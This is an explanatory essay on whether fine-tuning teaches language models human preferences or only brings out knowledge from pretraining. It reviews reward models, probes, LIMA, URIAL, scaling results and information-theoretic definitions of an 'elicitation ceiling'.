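# Whether tuning teaches a language model human preferences or only brings out what it already knows

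## How language models are made to judge what people prefer

Developers of chat assistants often need to know which of two answers a person would prefer, but they usually can't ask a person every time, so many use a language model as the judge. For example, a user might be panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another starts with reassurance, then suggests one quick run-through and some rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses two replies like these to illustrate style and doesn't report which one people preferred, but suppose that most people prefer the warmer one. A *preference pair* consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the response that people preferred.

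Suppose that a model chooses between such replies little better than chance, and that after training on 10,000 preference pairs it usually picks the preferred reply in pairs it has not seen. This improvement fits two explanations equally well. The model may have learned from the labels what people prefer, for example that frightened people want some acknowledgement before the advice. Or it may have already learned this from internet text, where people often comfort each other, and the labels only trained it to pick the reply people would rather get instead of the one that is more correct or more common online. The second explanation is close to the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the claim that nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from its first training and that later training mainly selects style and format.

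### Base models and tuned models

Training a language model begins with *pretraining*. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting *pretrained* or *base* model continues text, which is different from answering questions. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

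*Tuning* here means any such further training, whether it changes the model's weights or adds new trained parameters. Developers usually tune a model first on example instructions with good answers, and then on preferences. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common tuning method that saves computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices that adjust their effect.

Both models had the fact about Bush, and tuning changed what the model did with it. Whether the same holds for judgments of preference is hard to test, because nearly every model that people use as a judge has already been tuned. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied four families of models but used only tuned versions, since its experiments depended on question-answering. Most of those models had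 probably been trained on preference data too. If a chat model judges well without examples, that is weak evidence of what its base model could have done.

### Preference pairs and reward models

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 preference pairs from the chip maker NVIDIA. Three to five people judged each pair independently. They could call either response slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid. The researchers kept the three judgments of each pair that agreed most, discarded the pair if even those three differed widely, and otherwise averaged them. Pairs that averaged out to a tie stayed in the dataset but were not used to train reward models.

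The filtered data is a cleaned-up version of what people prefer. Annotators in the published data agree very closely (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the filtering. Without it, people do not reliably agree even with themselves. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged the same responses again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden, they favoured the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to expect any judge to match individual labels perfectly. The label is also only relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen response may be wrong, as long as it is better than the alternative.

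A *reward model* is a model trained on preference pairs to give each response a score. The usual way to build one is to take a language model and attach a small extra layer, called a head, that turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

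If the warm reply scores 1.5 and the blunt one 0.4, the difference is 1.1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers the warm reply is about 75%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

With the scores above, the loss is 0.29 if people preferred the warm reply and 1.39 if they preferred the blunt one. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is then log 2, or about 0.693. The algorithm changes the weights to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences between scores.

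The loss in this formula falls whether the weights come to encode a new fact about people or the head finds a signal that was already in the model. In some reward models, only the head is trained. *OR Else* (2026) froze a small Llama model with about a billion parameters and trained a head with about a million parameters on 8,000 pairs. Such a head can only use features that the frozen model already computes, though the labels still determine how it combines them.

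### Getting a judgment without training a reward model

The simplest alternative is *zero-shot judgment*, in which the prompt contains the two responses and a question, but no labelled examples. Maiya and colleagues label the responses Choice 1 and Choice 2, and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens "1" and "2" as its answer. Because models tend to favour one position regardless of content, they then swap the responses, ask again and average the results. Another common prompt, which Lambert reproduces, tells the model to act as an impartial judge and write a short explanation before giving its verdict. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) also presents each pair in both orders, but averages the judge's accuracy over the two passes, so a judge that always chose the first response would score exactly 50%. The same model can score differently under each of these procedures,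 so a zero-shot accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the procedure is stated.

*Few-shot prompting* puts some labelled pairs in the prompt before the new pair, without changing the model's weights. The examples show the model what form of answer to give. They may also give it new information, such as that these annotators dislike long replies, so a gain from few-shot prompting doesn't prove that the model already knew everything it needed.

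Another method skips the question and compares the likelihood the model assigns to each response. A response's likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, and the judge picks the response with the higher likelihood. This is a crude measure when applied to a base model. Longer responses are less likely because they have more tokens (adjusting for length helps), and likelihood tracks what people write, which may not be what they like to receive. Direct preference optimisation makes likelihood more useful by tuning the model on preference pairs. A response's score is then the change in its likelihood relative to the untuned model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that these implicit scores are generally worse at judging responses than explicit reward models.

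The last method bypasses the model's output. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a judgment from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Maiya and colleagues build theirs in a few steps:

1. Give the model the pair, followed by a sentence stating that the better one is Choice 1. Record the activations at the final token.
2. Do the same with a sentence that ends in Choice 2.
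3. Subtract from each recording the average for its kind, which removes the effect of the words "1" and "2" themselves, and take the difference between the two.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the human label from this difference.

In a version without labels, the last step is instead to find the direction along which the differences vary most, on the assumption that this direction reflects the model's judgment. This doesn't show which end of the direction means "preferred". Both versions beat zero-shot prompting in nearly every test that Maiya and colleagues ran. However, most of those tests concerned common sense or the quality of summaries and stories, and only one used people's preferences between chatbot answers.

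Probes can match human labels far more often than a model's own answers do. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the better-looking answer is the worse one. The judges' verdicts, averaged over both answer orders, agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. Probes on the same judges reached 84.6%. Some of that reflects the benchmark's design, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9%, but the probes still reached 68.6% with length and other surface features removed. On hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, the probes had no advantage, scoring 55.5% against 58.2% for the order-averaged verdicts.

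Probes find hidden knowledge in some places and very little in others. They are also easy to get wrong. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, first reported that a linear probe picked the preferred reply 84.5% of the time, then measured again on the same model and data and got about 61%. Even a probe that works shows only that a classifier can extract the information. Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether a judge model used that information to reach its verdict.

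They also tuned one judge, a model with 24 billion parameters, on 3,349 human labels. The share of its answers in the expected format rose from 0.3% to 100%. Its accuracy fell on the safety questions and rose by only 2.5 points on the rest, so in this run the model mostly learned the answer format. They used a standard recipe without adjusting its settings, and a better run might have taught the model more.

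### What accuracy on held-out pairs measures

The usual test of a judge is *held-out accuracy*, the share of pairs kept out of training on which the judge picks the response that people preferred. Guessing gives 50%. The test needs separate pairs because a model can memorise the ones it trains on. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained a model to predict which scientific hypotheses experts favour. One way of choosing the training pairs gave nearly 90% accuracy on those pairs but under 60% on new ones. The head trained for *OR Else* reached 60–61% on its training pairs, and its accuracy on new pairs is unknown.

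Benchmarks differ in what they count as the right choice. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge can pick the best of four responses, so guessing scores 25%. Most of its labels record whether a response is accurate or obeys an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u", rather than which response people liked. Skywork-Reward-V2, a small trained reward model with 8 billion parameters, led the published table with 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable general model of the time, scored 79.5% working from a prompt. On mathematics, Gemini scored higher, with 89.8% against Skywork's 77.6%. The two judges were built from different base models, so the comparison can't show how much tuning contributed to either one's performance.

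Even an honest held-out test has a limit. If the test pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs, they share its kinds of prompts, its annotators and its quirks, and a judge can score well by learning the quirks. A difference between the examples a judge was trained on and those it is tested on is called a *distribution shift*. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured one directly. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on the true labels of HelpSteer3 and tested it on three datasets, all of them about helpfulness:

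| Test pairs | Trained on HelpSteer3 | Trained on the test dataset's own training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.5% | 77.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 61.0% | 72.6% |

The last row is the most informative. Anthropic's pairs are harder for any judge to predict, but the same model did 11.6 points better on them after training on pairs of that kind, so much of what it had learned from HelpSteer3 did not carry over. Tuning may have taught the model the patterns in one dataset more than it brought out a general sense of what people like. Or the two groups of annotators may have wanted different things. We can't tell from this experiment, because the datasets differ in too many ways. For example, preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Still, testing a judge on unfamiliar material can show that it has only learned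 its training set, which testing it on more of the same material cannot do.

### Why the answer matters

The answer affects where to spend effort. If a strong model already knows what people prefer, better prompts or a few hundred labels should bring out most of that knowledge, and paying for another 40,000 labeled pairs would mostly waste money. If the model learns preferences from the labels, their number and quality limit how well it can judge. If the model lacks this knowledge and tuning cannot supply it, only better pretraining will help.

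Whether tuning teaches a model human preferences or only brings out what it already knows matters most where people struggle to judge. Wang and colleagues already required annotators to have relevant degrees to compare answers on science and engineering, and work experience in software to compare code. At some point, even specialists may be unable to tell reliably which of two answers is better. If labels only show a model which question to answer, people could still label the easy cases and let the model use its own knowledge to judge the hard ones. This is the hope behind weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one. But if the model has to learn that knowledge from the labels, someone must be able to label the hard cases correctly, and the model will learn any mistakes they make.

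## The argument that tuning adds no knowledge of preferences

The view that tuning only brings out what a model already knows covers three claims. The weakest is that most of what a tuned judge knows about preferences comes from pretraining. A stronger claim is that no amount of tuning can add to what the judge already knew. This supposed limit is called the *elicitation ceiling*, where *elicitation* means getting a model to use knowledge it already has. The strongest claim is that a good prompt is enough to reach the ceiling, which would make tuning unnecessary.

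Each of these claims can be true while the next one is false. Suppose the best judgment anyone can draw from an untuned model picks the preferred reply in 70 of 100 new pairs, where guessing would get 50, and tuning on many labels raises this to 78. Pretraining then accounts for most of the knowledge, 20 of the 28 points above chance, but 70 is not a ceiling. Suppose instead that no tuned version ever gets past 70 and the best known prompt gets 58. Then 70 is a ceiling, but no known prompt reaches it.

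### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument for the strongest claim runs as follows:

1. Pretraining gives a strong model a grasp of human preferences at least as good as anything labels could teach it.
2. Preference data are too few to teach new concepts, so tuning only changes how much weight the model gives to concepts it already has.
3. If tuning only reweights existing concepts, no tuned judge can beat the best judgment available from the untuned model.
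4. A good prompt delivers that judgment.

Premises 2 and 3 are enough to imply a ceiling, though it would be low if the model's grasp of preferences were poor. Premise 1 implies that the ceiling is high, but can't establish a ceiling by itself. A model that already understands people as well as any labels could teach it to might still gain from labels if its errors differ from those in the labels.

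Premise 3 contains a hidden step, though it looks like a matter of definition. In the case of the user who is panicking about a presentation, an untuned model may well have concepts of warmth, brevity and sound advice. If tuning leads it to count warmth twice as heavily as brevity, it gains no new concept, but it may learn a new fact about these particular people, namely how much they care about warmth. A defender can answer that the right weighting was already available in the model, as one of countless possible weightings. This answer preserves the ceiling, but the ceiling then rules out almost nothing, because a judgment would count as available even if nobody could find it without the labels.

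### Who holds which premise

The clearest statements of premise 1 come from researchers who worry about supervising models more capable than their supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) wrote that a weak supervisor need not teach a strong model new capabilities and only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows". Their reason is the intuition that a model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) hold that pretrained models already have rich representations of concepts such as helpfulness. They conclude that we "should not need to teach LMs much about these concepts", which leaves room for some teaching.

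Premise 2 comes from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LIMA*. Their hypothesis covers a model's capabilities as well as its knowledge, and they infer from it that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, applied the idea to reward models. They argue that tuning data are a minuscule share of the data a model trains on, and that several lines of evidence suggest tuning does not teach "new concepts or knowledge". One of the two works they cite for this is *LIMA*, which did not train or test a reward model. Clymer and colleagues also concede that tuning on examples of a task could teach a model new facts and skills. To estimate a model's capabilities, they tune it on at most 650 examples, so that fine-tuning stays clearly distinct from training.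 If that distinction depends on the number of examples, premise 2 may not hold for a model tuned on 650,000 labels, even if it holds for one tuned on 650.

Premise 3 is easiest to find as an assumption behind a measurement. Burns and colleagues estimate the most a strong model can do by tuning it on correct labels, and they describe the result as corresponding to "everything the strong model knows". That description is accurate only if the model learned nothing from those labels.

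Support for premise 4 is less consistent. Burns and colleagues found that few-shot prompting was competitive with tuning on many general language tasks, but only for their largest models. Wen and colleagues report that base models given a highly optimised zero-shot prompt often did no better than guessing on tests that included preferences between assistant replies. The same models did far better after training on labels they had generated themselves. That training used no outside labels, so the models probably already had the knowledge but the prompt failed to bring it out, which would satisfy premise 1 but not premise 4.

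In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert describes post-training (all the tuning that follows pretraining) as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". He compares it to Formula 1, where a team starts the year with a new chassis and engine, then gains most of its speed by working on aerodynamics and other systems. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small model whose average score on a set of evaluations rose from 35 to 48 between versions, while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

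Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong because post-training changes far more than style. When reinforcement learning rewards base models for correct answers to mathematics problems, they start to write out long chains of reasoning and also score better on other reasoning tests. He thinks this training mostly strengthens behaviour that was already latent in the models. He accepts that post-training can also teach new skills, and says only that eliciting old ones is far more efficient, which does not imply any limit on what post-training can teach. The kind of training may also matter less than it seems. Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that treating supervised tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery is too coarse.

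None of these works asserts all four premises. The argument depends most on premise 2, because without it the model could learn from the labels whatever pretraining left out.

### What a thousand examples did

The best-known evidence for premise 2 dates from May 2023. Zhou and colleagues tuned the base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts with good replies and no preference pairs. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated the tuned model's reply equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

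When the researchers tuned a smaller LLaMA on up to 16 times as many answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, ChatGPT's ratings of its replies stayed flat. But adding just 30 example conversations to the original 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in ten test chats from 45.2% to 76.1%. A model seems unlikely to learn how conversation works from 30 examples, so this result favours the view that tuning brings out what the model already knows.

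However, the experiment measured how much people liked the model's replies, and a model that writes likeable replies can't necessarily tell which of two replies people will prefer. The 1,000 examples also reflected a lot of human judgment. Each Stack Exchange answer was the top answer to its question and had a score of at least 10 from users' votes. The researchers picked stories by hand from among the most popular on Reddit, and wrote 200 of the replies themselves in a uniform tone. This selection made a difference, as a model tuned on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher on a six-point scale than one tuned on unfiltered answers.

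Seven months later, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, did without tuning altogether. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed text of 1,011 tokens in front of every question. It consists of a description of a helpful and responsible assistant, followed by three questions with polished answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded replies to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The averages were:

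| Base model | URIAL prompt, no tuning | Tuned chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With a bare template instead of the URIAL prompt, Llama 2 70B scored only 3.33, so a page of text could provide nearly all of the apparent benefit of tuning. The graders were AI models, but they agreed with human graders in 87.8% of paired comparisons. Lin and colleagues note that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

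"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compares Llama 2 7B before and after tuning, token by token. The tuned model wrote replies, and at each position the researchers checked which token the base model would have chosen, given the same text so far. The base model's first choice was the same token 77.7% of the time, and the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three choices 92.2% of the time. Most of the tokens that changed were matters of style, such as "However" and "Thank", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings.

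This is weaker evidence about models that judge replies than about models that write them. At each step the base model reads text that the tuned model has already written, which steers it towards the same continuation. A judge's verdict may be a single token, "1" or "2", so two models could agree on 99% of the tokens in an explanation and still choose opposite replies. The URIAL prompt also gave the base model outside information about what people tend to like, because Lin and colleagues modelled its answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

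### What more examples added

The main reply came in October 2024. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that earlier experiments had mostly tested chat, where a change of style goes a long way. They tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one task at a time, using from 100 to about 10,000 examples, and counted correct answers. On mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps, accuracy rose roughly as a power law:

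P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is accuracy, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant fitted to the results. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The law can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but within this range the curves did not flatten as LIMA's had.

Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the errors of Llama 3 models by type. Formatting errors had mostly gone after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more data. They also found that Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems when tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% when tuned on 1,000 mathematics examples. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, using the instructions from *LIMA*, it preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers 84.4% of the time. Preference ratings can evidently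 fail to reflect a threefold difference in correctness, which is a reason for caution about the ratings behind both LIMA and URIAL.

The rising curves don't necessarily show that tuning taught these models something new. A model may need thousands of examples before it reliably applies an ability it already has, as Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge. Lambert points out that most of the gains from very large tuning sets come early in training, and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new to a model. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) blame the dispute on vague words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They restate the hypothesis as a claim about how short a program can adapt a pretrained model to a task. This version doesn't require performance to level off after a few examples.

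In another experiment, which comes closer to settling the matter, Raghavendra and colleagues used tuning to teach a model facts that its pretraining text almost certainly did not contain. They tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 news events from after March 2023, when its pretraining data ended. Then they asked questions that required it to use each fact. For example, one question asked for the father of whoever recorded Spotify's most popular song of 2023. (The song was "Flowers" by Miley Cyrus, whose father is Billy Ray Cyrus.) Accuracy rose from 12% to 37%. In a version that had first practised this kind of reasoning on older material, it rose from 27% to 55%.

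These tests weaken the reasoning behind premise 2, which is that tuning data are too small a share of all training data to teach anything new. The model learned from a hundred news events, which are a tiny share of that data. However, none of the tests measured judgment of preferences.

### How much a single label can tell a model

Some arithmetic shows why a few labels can go a long way. Suppose that a model has 1,000 concepts that might explain the labels, such as warmth, brevity, accuracy or agreement with the user, and that all of them are equally likely. Picking one takes log₂(1000), or about 10 bits, since ten yes-or-no answers can tell 1,024 options apart. A label that was always right could supply up to one bit. A label that is right 75% of the time supplies less:

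1 − [0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25)] ≈ 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits

Dividing 10 bits by 0.19 gives about 53 labels. The 75% figure is fairly pessimistic, since the human raters in *LIMA* agreed 78% to 82% of the time, counting cases where only one rater called a tie as half an agreement.

Fifty-three labels is the best case, which assumes that the labels' errors are independent, that any two concepts favour different replies in half of the pairs, and that the learner uses all the information in the labels. A cruder learner that keeps whichever concept matches the most labels would need up to about 150 to bring the risk of a wrong pick below 5%. Concepts that overlap more are even harder to tell apart, because fewer labels distinguish them. If thoroughness and length favour the same reply in 95% of pairs, only one label in twenty helps.

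A few hundred labels could plausibly select a concept that the model already has, but it doesn't follow that 40,000 labels only select. At 0.19 bits each, they could carry about 7,600 bits, enough for more than 700 choices of this size. The arithmetic doesn't establish whether the remaining bits are unused, adjust the weights of many concepts or build new ones.

Selecting a concept can also involve learning about people. If the candidates are the tastes of different groups, picking the right one means finding out what a particular group likes. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. A model can easily tell whether a poem mentions the sun, but it can't know that someone prefers such poems without some evidence.

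### Preference data on a larger scale

Preference datasets are also not always small. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. The models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and trained on each pair only once. On tests where the worse answer is well written but wrong or off-topic, the loss kept falling for models of every size as the data grew. On questions with a checkable answer, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones did.

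If labels only selected a concept, most of the improvement should have come within the first few thousand pairs, but it continued far beyond that. However, a falling loss doesn't always mean better choices, because loss also falls when a model becomes surer of choices it was already getting right. The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model also dropped abruptly after about 12.6 million pairs. The researchers take this to mean that the model had found a more general representation of preferences, but one abrupt drop in one run is weak evidence for that.

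On tests of subjective preference, such as which of two chatbot answers a user liked, more data brought no clear improvement. Some of these tests reward longer or richer answers, and style affected the models' judgments less as training went on. The researchers favour this explanation, which is simpler than a ceiling on what the models could learn. Labels that reflect the wrong people's tastes would produce flat results even if the right labels could have taught the model a lot.

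Another result from the same work fits elicitation better. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from across Stack Exchange, and the same model on pairs from its mathematics board alone. On preferences between chatbot answers, the first version scored 62.8% and the second 62.9%. Votes on mathematics answers contain little about what chatbot users like, so these labels may have brought out a general sense of a good answer that the model already had. Or they may have taught it something useful in both places, such as checking whether an answer is complete. Without a score for the untuned model, we can't tell how much the labels added.

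Some of what reward models keep from pretraining is bias rather than knowledge. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". One built on Llama, by the same developer and with the same preference data, gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom". The researchers traced this difference to the base models. The finding supports the weak claim that much of a reward model's preferences come from pretraining. But it counts against premise 1, because two models that lean in opposite directions can't both accurately represent what people in general prefer.

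To see whether labels could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during training, but overcoming most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. That is far more than 53, probably because few of the pairs had much to do with love or freedom. In two reward models from another team, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's training method deliberately preserves features of the original model. Llama and Gemma could both represent love and freedom from the start, so the labels only needed to change how much each concept counted. This reweighting, which premise 2 describes, still changed what the reward models preferred.

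## What it means for a model to know a preference before tuning

Claiming that there is an elicitation ceiling means comparing what a model knew about preferences before tuning with how well it can judge them afterwards. If "what it knew" means whatever its best tuned version can do, the claim can never be false. A model whose accuracy rose from 52% to 90% after tuning on a million labels would count as having known enough to reach 90% before tuning. Even a network with random weights would count as knowing preferences, since it could learn to judge them from enough text and labels.

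This circular definition is easy to adopt by accident. Burns and colleagues came close to it with their score for a model tuned on correct labels. That score is better called target-tuned capability, because it includes anything the model learned from the labels.

A testable ceiling needs a rule R that limits how anyone may draw the knowledge out:

K(M, R) = the highest accuracy on new pairs that anyone can get from the untuned model M while keeping to R

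The claim is then that no tuned version of M scores above K(M, R), however many labels it trains on. This could be false. It is easy to refute under a strict rule, but as the rule loosens, it gets closer to being true by definition again.

### One model under five rules

Suppose a base model is asked which of two answers is more helpful, and it agrees with people on 52% of new pairs. After tuning on 50 labelled pairs it agrees on 75%, and tuning on another 5,000 doesn't raise that figure. Did the model know before tuning which answers people find helpful? The table gives invented results for this model under five rules.

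| What the rule allows | Accuracy on new pairs | Did the model already know? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot answers | 52% | No |
| A linear probe on the untuned model | 73% | Almost entirely |
| Training 100 of the model's parameters | 63% | About half |
| A small number of labels | 75% with 50 labels, 52% with 20 | Yes if the limit is 50, no if it is 20 |
| A short program that uses the model | 75% with 50,000 bits | Yes, if 50,000 bits is short |

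Whether tuning exceeds what a model already knows also depends on how we define knowledge. Tuning exceeded the model's prior knowledge by 23 points if we count only zero-shot answers, but never exceeded it if we count whatever 50 labels can bring out.

Judging what a model knows by its zero-shot answers is the strictest rule and probably the least fair, because a model can fail to use what it knows. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of this problem for facts. It defines a model's knowledge of a question, relative to a scoring method, as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the method scores the correct answer higher. The definition applies to preferences almost unchanged, since a preference pair is already a pair to rank.

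"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" asked three models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. It compared a linear probe with three scores based on the model's output: the likelihood of an answer, the likelihood adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The probe found more knowledge than any of the output scores, by a relative average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

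All three models were already tuned to follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what hidden knowledge a base model has. Probes are also harder to trust for preferences than for facts. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on about 2,000 labelled questions and excluded any about the facts they tested. This is a good safeguard for facts, because learning who wrote one novel doesn't tell you who wrote another. But each preference label is evidence about the next pair. If the annotators usually chose the shorter answer, the probe can learn to favour short answers, whether or not the model knew that people like them. Some of the 73% in the table could have come from the probe's labels.

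The probe also has to be simple. A transformer's activations preserve all the information in the text it reads, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues note, so a powerful enough probe could work out the preference by itself. With no limit on the probe, every model would again count as knowing any preference.

Limiting the number of labels is the most practical rule, but the number only roughly measures how much a model could have learned. A hundred news events were enough to teach Llama 3 8B new facts because each event came as text, which carries more information than a label. Fifty preference labels supply at most about 50 bits. That is too little to teach a model what a helpful answer is, but enough for it to learn several things about the annotators who chose the labels.

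### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count information directly. They describe a task T by its possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a function that scores the outputs. For preference judgment, an input would be a prompt with two responses, and the output "1" or "2" would score a point if it matched what people preferred. They define the complexity of the task at score d as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches d:

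C(T, d) = length of the shortest program that scores at least d on T

C(T, d | M) = length of the shortest such program when it can also use model M's weights

I(T, d; M) = C(T, d) − C(T, d | M)

The last quantity, I, is the information the model holds about the task. If the shortest program without the model were a billion bits long and the shortest with it were 5,000, the model would contain nearly all of the information needed. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many tasks of practical interest, C(T, d) is large and C(T, d | M) is small.

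Always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on the adversarial pairs of LLMBar. A one-line program can do this without a language model, so C(T, 79.9%) is tiny. A model with the same score may therefore hold almost no information about what people prefer.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but any working program gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote their programs in Python, leaving out the code of standard libraries, and built them in three ways. Some programs contain a compressed set of training examples and tune the model on them. Others contain the weights of a small trained adapter such as LoRA. The shortest mostly contain a compressed prompt, with a few examples and sometimes a description of the task.

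Without any adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of Olmo3-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. The script that runs a prompting method takes up 3,704 bits, so if this program was a prompt, its contents came to only about 80 bytes. A program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, from 22.63 to 34.43. Much larger programs were required for following instructions that a computer can check, such as "use only lowercase", where the models' best scores took slightly over ten million bits (1.25 megabytes).

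The researchers also compared checkpoints from different stages of training. The highest GSM8K score they could get from Olmo3-7B was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining, though the latter took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any gain. So post-training let programs hundreds of times shorter reach scores that were already attainable, which is a good description of elicitation. Shorter programs may have been enough partly because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

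The random network had the same architecture and went through the same adaptation methods but learned almost nothing, so the 67.6% must have depended on pretraining.

But post-training also raised the best score. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, it rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K. Under these definitions, post-training can itself count as a very long program applied to the pretrained model, so the higher score requires more bits but doesn't exceed a limit on what the pretrained model can reach. Vergara-Browne and colleagues find no principled program length at which adaptation stops being superficial, and they don't choose one.

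They did not test judgment of preferences. Finding a short program proves that the model lacked little information, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it lacked a lot, since there may be a shorter program that nobody has tried. They also could not measure C(T, d), the complexity of the task without a model, so they have no figure for I.

A further difficulty with preferences is that a short program can contain exactly the fact about people that the model was missing. The measure counts the bits in the finished program, not the work of finding it. "Prefer the short answer unless the question is technical" is a very short program, but it might take thousands of labels to discover that these annotators want this.

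The tuning program can also be long when people supply little information about their preferences. In the invented case, the program that tunes the model on 50 pairs has to contain the text of those pairs. At 500 tokens per pair and 2 bits per token after compression, that text takes 50,000 bits. Measured by program length, the model was missing up to 50,000 bits, although the labels gave it only 50 bits of information about what people preferred.

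### Counting trained parameters

Another way to limit what tuning can add is to let it change very few of the model's parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. As the number of trained parameters grew, the share recovered followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off. The pattern held across many kinds of tasks and model families, though the result is about capabilities in general rather than preference judgment.

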